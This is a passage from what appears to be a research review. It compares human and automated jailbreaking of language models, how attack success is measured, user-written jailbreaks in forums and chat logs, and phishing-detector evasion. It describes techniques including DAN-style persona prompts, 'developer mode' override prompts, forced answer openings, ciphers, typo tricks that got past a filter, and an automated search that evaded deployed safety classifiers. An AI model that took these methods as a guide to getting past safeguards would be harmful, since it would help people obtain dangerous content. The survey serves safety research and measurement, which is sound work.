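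Automated search has become stronger since 2024. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a program that designs whole attack systems and scores them on HarmBench. The resulting systems also succeeded on every goal in two other test sets. Five annotators checked 200 answers and found that about 91% of those the automatic judge had counted as successes were real successes.

Attacks not adapted to the target can backfire. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) tests jailbreak tools on agents, which combine a model with software that lets it take actions. In many combinations of model and software, GCG and AutoDAN did worse than the plain harmful request, probably because the added text looked suspicious. Attacks that disguise the request through meaning, such as role-play, worked better. No single tool worked against every combination.

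The main evidence that automation beats people comes from Dreadnode, a company that develops red-teaming tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of the company's online platform. The users worked on 30 security puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string. When they automated at least part of their attack, they solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

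Users chose their own methods, so the groups may differ in other ways. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled. They were also more persistent, averaging 472.5 attempts per session, compared with 8 in manual sessions. Part of this difference comes from the sorting rules, because Mulla and colleagues labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Somebody who tried three prompts and lost interest therefore counts as a failure of the manual method. Puzzle difficulty matters too, since few users would write a script for a puzzle they could quickly solve by hand.

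In 187 of the 347 cases counted as automated, the user also attacked the same puzzle by hand. The success rate was 63.1% in these mixed cases and 76.9% in the purely automated ones. The results therefore compare people who use programs with people who don't, and they don't directly test whether a program can replace a person. Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

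Combining human direction with automated attacks is becoming easier. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dreadnode describes an agent that takes an objective in ordinary language, then writes and runs the attack scripts. A person still decides what to attack and which strategies to explore.

### Large public competitions

Public competitions show what large numbers of motivated people can do, but they don't include a matched automated search for comparison. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks through third-party material had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100%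 for most models within ten tries.

A later contest covered only prompt injection and added the requirement that the assistant carry out a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

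A few people accounted for much of that success. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the groups came from one person each. Attacks in the largest group present the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. They worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. A program can easily apply such a template to new cases, though finding one may take a talented person.

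The contest also showed that attacks transfer better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. Any search that needs a model's weights has to run on open models, which were generally the easier targets here, so the failures it finds may reveal little about the best-defended products.

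Most of these results make sense if an attack's success depends mainly on adapting to the target and on the number of tries. Programs with default settings did worse than people who could adjust after every refusal. A tuned search did better than two of the three people who attempted every scenario, but one run of it did worse than a crowd. People with scripts did better than people without them and also made far more attempts.

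Testing this explanation would take an experiment in which people and programs have the same goals, access, conversation length, judge, and budget in queries or money. The researchers would also have to assign people at random to work with or without tools, and run each search as many times as there are people. None of the studies above did all of this.

### What the success rates measure

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which apply even to a well-matched experiment. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

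Chouldechova and colleagues found a mistake in a published comparison of GCG with a method called Generation Exploitation. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, but GCG got one answer per request, while the other method drew 392 and kept the best. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best method succeeded 88% of the time on the same model and many stayed below 60%, though that study used a different judge.

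Some of the requests in such tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that the earlier study had filed under prohibited political activities. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate in that category would be 100%, even though most of the answers wouldn't clearly break the policy.

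The comparisons between people and programs mostly fail the condition of conceptual coherence. Scale AI's human figure is the share of behaviours that up to three people could break in half an hour each. The figure from the 29 scenarios is the share that at least one person in a crowd could break, and Dreadnode's is the share of puzzles that a typical user solved. The choice of measure can make the same model look almost invulnerable or moderately weak. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting the scenarios in which at least one attack worked would give 13 of 37, or 35.1%, from the same data.

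Attack success rates in competitions also depend on who takes part. In one scenario of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% of the time with it. A detector is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the difference more likely arose because different people submitted different attacks to the two versions.

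Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how far the choice of judge and budget can change the result. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests from AdvBench, then scored the answers in three ways. One judge looked for refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which used the formula

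score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. An answer rated 3 and 4 therefore passes, while one rated 3 and 3 does not.

The three judges' results differed most for attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Their success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. They ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids a refusal but gives no help.

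The number of tries had a similar effect. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals against Vicuna, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in layers of fiction. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per goal, and the fiction attack had only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. They also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

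In another test, the researchers asked Llama 2 each of the 50 unmodified requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer depended heavily on who or what judged the answers: 100% according to the phrase check, 80% according to the classifier, 50% according to Qwen3, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers.

These figures come from old or small models and a short list of requests, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much chance affected the results. They also did not check Qwen3's judgments against independent human labels, and Qwen3 helped write or guide two of the attacks it later judged. Even so, the judges disagreed so much that a 20-point gap between people and programs could easily come from the scoring.

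### Whether a success helps an attacker

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Jailbreaks may make errors more likely, because a model that has to decode a cipher or play a role has less capacity for the actual question. Researchers call this loss of ability a jailbreak tax.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. The researchers disguised multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mainly in biology, in the same way that an attacker would disguise a harmful request. They then compared accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

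loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Much of the difference arises because stronger models can read ciphers that weaker ones can't. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that requires the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tests recall. GCG's noise strings caused almost no loss on any model, so an attack that looks like gibberish can still be useful once it gets through.

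Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology requests to three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, which almost always blocked most of the jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. One prompt-injection template evaded them 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced ability by 10% to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a request past the classifiers when placed in front of it, combined high evasion with a small loss of ability on all three models. It evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced ability by less than 5%. The automated search clearly outperformed a collection of jailbreaks made largely by people. But it had been run against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, while the other jailbreaks were fixed templates, so adaptation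 may again explain much of its advantage.

Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for real misuse because they list the correct answer among the options and don't require anyone to carry out a long project. In a preliminary test on a task that required several steps of action, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance much more on complicated work than on answering questions.

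A correct answer may also add nothing to what the attacker could do already. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red teaming usually stops as soon as harmful content appears. They propose measuring harmful uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with ordinary tools such as a search engine:

*U* = performance with the model / performance with ordinary tools alone

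If 10% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it with the model, *U* is 3. A jailbreak that only produces instructions anyone could look up leaves *U* close to 1, although it would count as a full success on HarmBench.

The experiment they recommend compares people using ordinary tools, the model alone, and people using the model. The model-only condition shows whether people add anything to the model's output or merely pass it on. Since asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, the tasks must be harmless substitutes, and researchers have to show that performance on the substitutes predicts performance on the real task.

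If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model creates a new capability. A small study can easily produce this result by chance. If the true success rate with ordinary tools is 5%, a control group of 20 will have no successes about 36% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for much larger samples and criticise existing uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing control groups. Their paper proposes a method but reports no new experiment.

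The experiments that compared human attackers with automated search did not measure uplift, which is how much the answers would help an attacker. They can show which method got more forbidden answers, but the answers from the other method might have been more useful to an attacker.

### Who the human attackers were

Hired testers and competitors differ from people who misuse models in practice. Scale AI's testers were native English speakers from the United States and Canada with university degrees, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a list of 240 behaviours that someone else had chosen. Li and colleagues note that a malicious person usually wants only a few harmful things, and can spend far longer than 30 minutes on each or bring in other people.

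Someone misusing a model may also know the subject better than the testers did. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked the testers to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model whose training was meant to remove it. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and needed more than half an hour per question, so the researchers dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than on HarmBench. Li and colleagues suspect that such attacks require specialist knowledge. If so, their results may understate what an expert could extract.

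Contestants have different incentives and information from real attackers. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, each challenge offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt, and longer prompts earned fewer points. A criminal has little reason to care about length. Dziemian and colleagues showed competitors the whole conversation before the injection and told them exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess both, so the researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn "rather than real-world attack frequencies". This bound holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the competitors.

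## Jailbreaks that users write: shared prompts and chat logs

People who jailbreak chatbots for their own reasons, rather than in tests or contests, leave evidence in the prompts they post for others to copy and in logs from chat services whose users agreed to have their conversations published. The main collections of both date from 2023 and 2024 and cover models such as GPT-3.5, which have long been superseded. Their success rates are out of date, but the collections are still the best public evidence of what people write and what they ask for.

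### Posted prompts, 2022 to 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active of them shared 36 over 250 days.

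To group the prompts, Shen and colleagues measured how many characters differed between each pair, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and looked for tightly linked groups. They found 131 groups. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The larger groups lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts.

The earliest and most widespread group contains the original "Do Anything Now" prompt (DAN) and its close variants. Prompts in another group also tell the model to discard earlier instructions, and claim that a developer mode is on and that the model's training data is too old to cover it. Other groups set the request in a fictional world, or ask for two answers, one normal and one from a character who opposes everything in the first. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared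 prompt. Most were close in meaning to harmless prompts for role-playing games, which makes them hard to filter.

The researchers tested 55 of these prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, and the researchers asked every question five times with every prompt. The prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. The same model answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks were not responsible for every success. They raised the success rate for illegal activity from 5.3% to 51.7% but lowered it for political lobbying from 96.7% to 89.6%, partly because when playing some of the characters, the model refused to write campaign emails that it would have written without a jailbreak.

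In November 2023, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate fell to 10.3%. The new version refused to answer even simple sums when they were attached to a jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Random typing errors in 10% of the words got around the safeguard and raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

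### What people try when they start from nothing

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreaks from similar places and sorted them by hand into five categories. They tested the jailbreaks with 161 harmful requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and human annotators read the answers.

| Category | What the prompt does | Number of prompts | Answers that weren't refusals |
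|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Asks the model to imitate a less restricted AI | 218 | 27% |
| Role play | Sets up a character or an imagined scene | 141 | 24% |
| Structured response | Dictates the language, format or opening of the answer | 42 | 20% |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these | 37 | 29% |
| Disguised intent | Claims to be research or a joke | 10 | 21% |

These rates are far lower than those in the Do Anything Now study, even though Yu, Liu and colleagues counted every answer other than a refusal as a success. One likely reason is that the earlier study included questions on topics such as legal and financial advice, which models often answered even without a jailbreak.

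The researchers then asked 92 people, half of them self-rated novices at jailbreaking and half self-rated experts, to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Nobody saw an example of a jailbreak beforehand. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts began by simply asking for the story, and the model refused them all. Most experts then imitated jailbreaks they knew, often down to the names of the characters. The novices had less to imitate and wrote more varied prompts. Some claimed to need the story to protect someone from harm, a type of jailbreak that the researchers had not found among the 448. Everybody who tried this got a detailed answer at least once.

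The task was mild, the model is now obsolete, and the participants were asked to break it, so their attempts don't count as failures in ordinary use. But the result gives a reason to doubt that forum posts cover everything users might think of. People who read the forums tend to write prompts like the ones posted there, whereas somebody who has never seen a jailbreak may tell the model a plausible lie and have little reason to post it.

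Some prompts never reach a public forum because their owners want to keep them working. Shen and colleagues found that one family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to share it where OpenAI might notice. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *JailbreakHunter* that researchers therefore have to look for new jailbreaks in users' conversations with models.

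### What the chat logs contain

The best-known set of logs is WildChat. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WILDCHAT*, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. Later researchers have used these logs to forecast how often models fail.

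At least one of two automatic toxicity classifiers flagged 10.5% of the users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. One of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, classed 88.5% of the toxic messages as sexual. This probably overstates the share of misuse that is sexual, because the tool checked for content such as sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and a polite request for help with a fake bank page would not have fit any of its categories.

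Zhao and colleagues also searched for well-known jailbreaks and found that many users had pasted exact copies from the internet. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times, in less than 1% of the conversations. DAN had the most users, 531, but the lowest success rate, 15.8%. A prompt called NsfwGPT had 294 users and succeeded 68.3% of the time. An answer counted as a success if either classifier flagged it as toxic, so the measure favours prompts for erotica over prompts for dangerous instructions, because such instructions can contain no offensive words.

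A free service that asks for no name is also likely to attract people with something to hide. Jin and colleagues expect more jailbreak attempts on such services than on a commercial platform like ChatGPT. The two largest public sets of logs also differ from each other. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.1% of users' messages in WildChat and 3.1% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate for chatbots in general.

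Chat logs reveal little about why people try jailbreaks, but a survey has asked users directly. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women among roughly 900 chatbot users said they had tried one. They gave three reasons about equally often: to explore what the chatbot could do (14.2% of everyone surveyed), for entertainment (13.4%), and to get information it had refused to give (13.2%). People could name more than one reason. Much jailbreaking is therefore play or curiosity, and even the third group includes people whose overcautious chatbot had refused a harmless question.

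Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six collections with a total of 2.2 million conversations, including WildChat and two public hacking events. They compared the complexity of jailbreaks and normal conversations, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability, and found almost no difference. The largest difference was in length, where a successful jailbreak would be longer than a normal conversation only about 60% of the time. They conclude that there is a limit to how complex users' jailbreaks get and that defenders don't face an endless arms race.

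The data don't fully support that conclusion. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model wrote something toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition counts an exchange of swearing as a jailbreak but misses a calm conversation in which the user obtains instructions for a poison. So the study mainly shows that toxic conversations are no more complex than others. It doesn't contradict the finding that posted jailbreaks are unusually long.

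### Counting the tactics

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) comes closest to directly comparing the attacks that users write with those that programs produce. Its method for extracting users' tactics has five steps.

1. Take every single-message conversation in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the user's message or the reply.
2. Send the users' messages to a model with light safety training. Keep those that get a harmful answer, on the theory that such a model would refuse a plain harmful request and that a message that gets through probably contains some trick. This left about 16,850 messages.
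3. Read about 200 of them by hand and define 35 tactics, to serve as examples.
4. Have GPT-4 separate the underlying request in each message from the tactics around it. For each tactic, GPT-4 quotes the relevant passage and, if the tactic is new, writes a definition.
5. Group tactics whose definitions mean nearly the same thing.

The 105,438 tactics that GPT-4 found fell into 5,688 groups. Some were familiar, but others had not been systematically documented, such as putting a content warning before the harmful text, treating it as a joke, or blaming the model in advance for not complying. The researchers ran the same analysis on jailbreaks from other sources, including PAIR and TAP, the two methods in which a language model writes the attacks, and PAP, which rewords requests using persuasion techniques.

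| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' chats | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| Posted jailbreaks from the Do Anything Now study | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |

The chats contained far more distinct tactics than the PAIR prompts, but there were also 42 times as many chat messages. If PAIR kept finding new tactics at the same rate, 16,854 of its prompts would contain about 6,800 tactics, more than the users' messages did. That rate would surely fall as tactics started to repeat, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

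The posted jailbreaks make a fairer comparison because the samples are closer in size. Even if PAIR kept finding new tactics at the same rate, it would reach only about 270 distinct tactics in 666 prompts, compared with 510 in the posted ones. The posted jailbreaks also use more tactics per prompt, a measure that doesn't depend on sample size in this way. This may be partly because they are longer, which gives GPT-4 more text to find tactics in.

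These counts measure variety, but they don't show how many of PAIR's 162 tactics are also among the users' 5,688. If nearly all were, PAIR's failures would be a narrow but genuine sample of what users do. The collection also leaves out conversations with more than one message, anything the moderation tool missed, and any attack that failed on the model in the second step.

A second experiment tested whether the extra variety matters. The researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests using random selections of the users' tactics, and compared the results with PAIR's on 159 requests from HarmBench. Both methods found at least one successful attack about equally often. Against GPT-4, users' tactics succeeded on 79.9% of the requests and PAIR on 78.6%. Users' tactics were better at finding several distinct attacks on the same request. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* measures this by averaging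 the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks within 30 tries, so a method that always found one attack but never a second would score 20%. On this measure, users' tactics scored 60.1% against GPT-4 and PAIR scored 44.9%. Against the small open model Vicuna, users' tactics scored 88.1%, PAIR 59.5%, and AutoDAN, the evolutionary search, 19.4%.

An attack success rate counts only the first success, so it does not show this difference. A developer who used only PAIR would learn that a model can be broken but would miss many of the ways users' tactics break it. The researchers later built WildJailbreak, a set of safety training examples, from attacks that use these tactics.

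### How tactics changed as models improved

Posted jailbreaks got longer during 2023, and Shen and colleagues noticed peaks in June, September and November, the months in which OpenAI introduced new versions of ChatGPT. To measure how jailbreaks changed, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 dated jailbreaks from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, kept it accurate, which suggests that each week's jailbreaks resembled those of the week before.

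Part of this stability may come from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. Many of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on prompts. The researchers sampled from it each day in proportion to the votes, so popular older prompts kept reappearing. Shen and colleagues also report that the site stopped updating after May 2023.

Sites like this one work much like an evolutionary search. People post variations, others try them and vote, the site lists the prompts with the most votes first, and readers copy and modify those. The process is slow, and its scoring differs somewhat from an attacker's, because a funny prompt may get votes that a duller, more dangerous one doesn't.

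*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies the techniques in a newer collection of adversarial conversations, most of which combine several techniques. Role play was the most common technique in these combinations, with 331 uses, 240 of which asked the model to act as a different AI. People still used DAN, and it succeeded at least once on every task where they tried it. They also used techniques that need several turns of conversation. Of 36 attacks that relied only on leading the model step by step towards the forbidden answer, 12 succeeded. Because all these conversations were deliberate attacks, they show which techniques people choose when trying to break a model, but not what happens in normal traffic.

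Specialists' newer jailbreaks differ from those shared on forums. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested use ciphers, and some combine several techniques. These came mainly from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and from the UK and US government institutes for AI safety. Only 42 of the 448 forum jailbreaks dictated the language or format of the answer. The shift to ciphers may be a response to better defences, since a classifier has to decode a message before it can recognise a harmful request. But specialists and forum users also differ in skill and motive, and no public collection includes jailbreaks by the same people across successive generations of models.

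### Letting a program choose among known jailbreaks

An unskilled attacker can find many jailbreaks but may not know which one works on a given model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studied how much a simple program could help with that choice. The study used 70 known jailbreaks. Nearly half were persona and role-play prompts of the kind that circulated on forums, including several versions of DAN. Most of the others were ciphers, encodings and instructions to begin the answer in a certain way.

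Trying all 70 jailbreaks on each of the 9,036 harmful practice questions would take more than 630,000 queries. The researchers instead used bandit algorithms, which need only one query per question, or 9,036 in total. For each question, the program picks one jailbreak, a judge model marks the answer as a success or failure, and the program adjusts its future choices. The program then applies what it has learned to 1,239 new questions.

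On 15 open models, the best of these algorithms did 37 percentage points better than choosing jailbreaks at random. When the attacker could try five different jailbreaks on each question, the average success rate reached 97%, though the models answered about 44% of the questions with no jailbreak. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the jailbreak that worked best across all the models succeeded only 6% of the time, but the program found others and reached 49%.

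An "average Jane" probably could not do this. Most people could not put together thousands of practice questions, a judge model and the code to connect them, and the program succeeded considerably less often when it had to learn without a practice phase. Someone more capable could run the practice phase on a downloaded model and publish the results for others. What the program learned on a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family worked almost as well on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Choices learned on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model transferred less well to a commercial product, xAI's Grok. They succeeded 21% of the time in a small trial, and the results varied with the settings and the time of day.

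Posted prompts and automated search are merging in one respect, because programs now select, combine and repair prompts that people have written, as AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer did in 2023. Yu, Liu and colleagues had a language model rework 766 prompts that had failed in their experiment, mostly by adding demands not to refuse and disguising sensitive words, and 729 of the reworked prompts produced the fake news story. One of their participants had independently discovered PAIR's method by passing the target's replies to ChatGPT and asking it for a better prompt.

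There is much less sign of attacks moving the other way, from automated search into real use. Piet and colleagues excluded optimised attacks such as GCG from their dataset because they consider such attacks rarer in practice, expensive and dependent on expertise. This is their judgment rather than a measurement, but the WildChat logs are consistent with it, since the seven most prominent jailbreaks there were all prompts copied from the web, with names like DAN and NsfwGPT. Searching recent logs for machine-made attacks would be a better test, though fluent ones would be hard to identify because they can look just like prompts written by a person.

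### Form, weakness and harm

How closely automated attacks resemble user-written jailbreaks in form depends on the search method. Among successful attacks on Vicuna, perplexity was about 9 for those built from users' tactics, 9 for PAIR's, 14 for AutoDAN's and more than 4,000 for GCG's. But two attacks can both have low perplexity and still differ. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on posted jailbreaks was worse at recognising both GCG and AutoDAN attacks than a method that ignored the wording and tested whether a suspicious prompt also got the model to answer other harmful questions.

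User-written and automated jailbreaks seem more alike in the weaknesses they exploit than in their form. Without any mathematics, users found the weakness that GCG exploits, which is a model's tendency to continue an agreeable opening. One pattern among the 448 prompts supplies the first words of the answer for the model to continue, and several of the 70 jailbreaks in the 2026 study tell the model how to begin. Persona prompts exploit the conflict between following instructions and refusing, whether a person or PAIR writes them. This similarity is an inference from how the attacks work, and none of these studies tested whether blocking one kind of attack also blocks the other.

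Some of these weaknesses have lasted for years. AIM, a persona prompt that casts the model as an amoral adviser to Machiavelli, was circulating by March 2023. It was the strongest prompt that Yu, Liu and colleagues tested, and it was still among the three best on average in the 2026 study, although only on open models.

The greatest mismatch is in the kind of harm. HarmBench contains requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, harassment and other illegal acts, while the content that the moderation tool flagged in WildChat was overwhelmingly sexual. A search using HarmBench would therefore target the wrong requests if a developer wanted to reduce the number of policy violations. Concentrating on requests that few people make may still be right if the aim is to prevent serious damage, because one useful answer about a weapon can matter more than thousands of erotic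 stories.

A jailbreak's popularity isn't evidence that it has done damage. Thousands of its readers may only want to see a chatbot swear. Researchers measured the attack success rates in these studies with questions they added to the prompts afterwards. The chat logs contain users' own requests and the model's answers, but they end with the conversation, so they can't show whether anybody acted on what they read.

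## Incident reports and field studies of real attackers

Evidence about attackers' methods and results comes from companies that defend working systems and from investigations that AI developers publish. The best field studies cover phishing, in which a web page imitates a real company's site to collect passwords. Many companies use machine learning to detect these pages. Researchers had repeatedly shown that a program could calculate small changes that would fool a detector, but nobody knew whether criminals did this.

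### Phishing pages that a working detector couldn't classify

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first checked the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident that involved gradient calculations or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They then examined data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the detector's decision threshold that human experts had to classify them.

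The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. This resembles one of the causes NIST gives for jailbreaks, which is that an input falls outside what safety training covered. An attacker can benefit from such a gap without knowing anything about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the remaining pages more closely and found techniques known for decades. According to Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, the 100 evasive pages the study identified used tricks such as blurry logos and added background patterns. Some phishers stretched a logo or changed the style of the company's name.

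Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers "use simple tactics to subvert ML-driven systems", because attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. But their evidence does not establish the claim in their paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

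One reason for caution is that the sample may include partly successful evasion but leave out the best attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind at a large security company. It compares each page with the sites of known brands and gives it a score for how likely it is to be an imitation. The system treats high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as harmless, and sends those in between to human analysts. If the detector in the 2022 study worked the same way, a page optimised well enough to get a very low score would have reached users without going to the analysts, and so would be missing from the sample.

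Boulila, Dacier and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* by studying emails that had passed every security layer at five companies and that recipients had reported as phishing over ten months. The sample therefore leaves out any message that also fooled its recipient.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found other simple tricks in a much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and used them to test detectors that recognise brands by their appearance. Six detectors missed an average of 38.6% of pages, even when the pages imitated brands they had learned. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that attackers had removed logos or login forms, changed a logo's colours, or written Facebook's lower-case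 name in capitals. The researchers also fooled detectors with their own optimised changes to logos, so such attacks are feasible, but phishers could often succeed without them.

Some of the misses may not have involved a trick. One detector, Phishpedia, apparently missed many pages because its reference images were incomplete or out of date. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos to those images, the share of pages it caught for the brands it had learned rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

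A phisher who gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. Yuan and colleagues showed legitimate and phishing pages to 470 people and found that the pages real phishers had made to evade detectors were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. Three of the four kinds of evasive page that the researchers made were about as deceptive as ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more suspicious. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants what the study was about, and some of the evasive pages fooled nearly all of them. Similarly, a jailbreaker who gets past a model's safeguards still fails if the answer is useless.

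### Research threat models and practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security. One talk there presented a survey in which practitioners apparently didn't regard most attacks in the research literature as a problem. Several people from industry at the seminar also said that "real attackers guess". However, Yuan and colleagues note that such surveys depend on how well practitioners understand these attacks, and practitioners can't report an optimised attack if they have never recognised one.

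Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed research published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of human effort. Researchers usually measured the resources an attack needed by the number of queries sent to the target.

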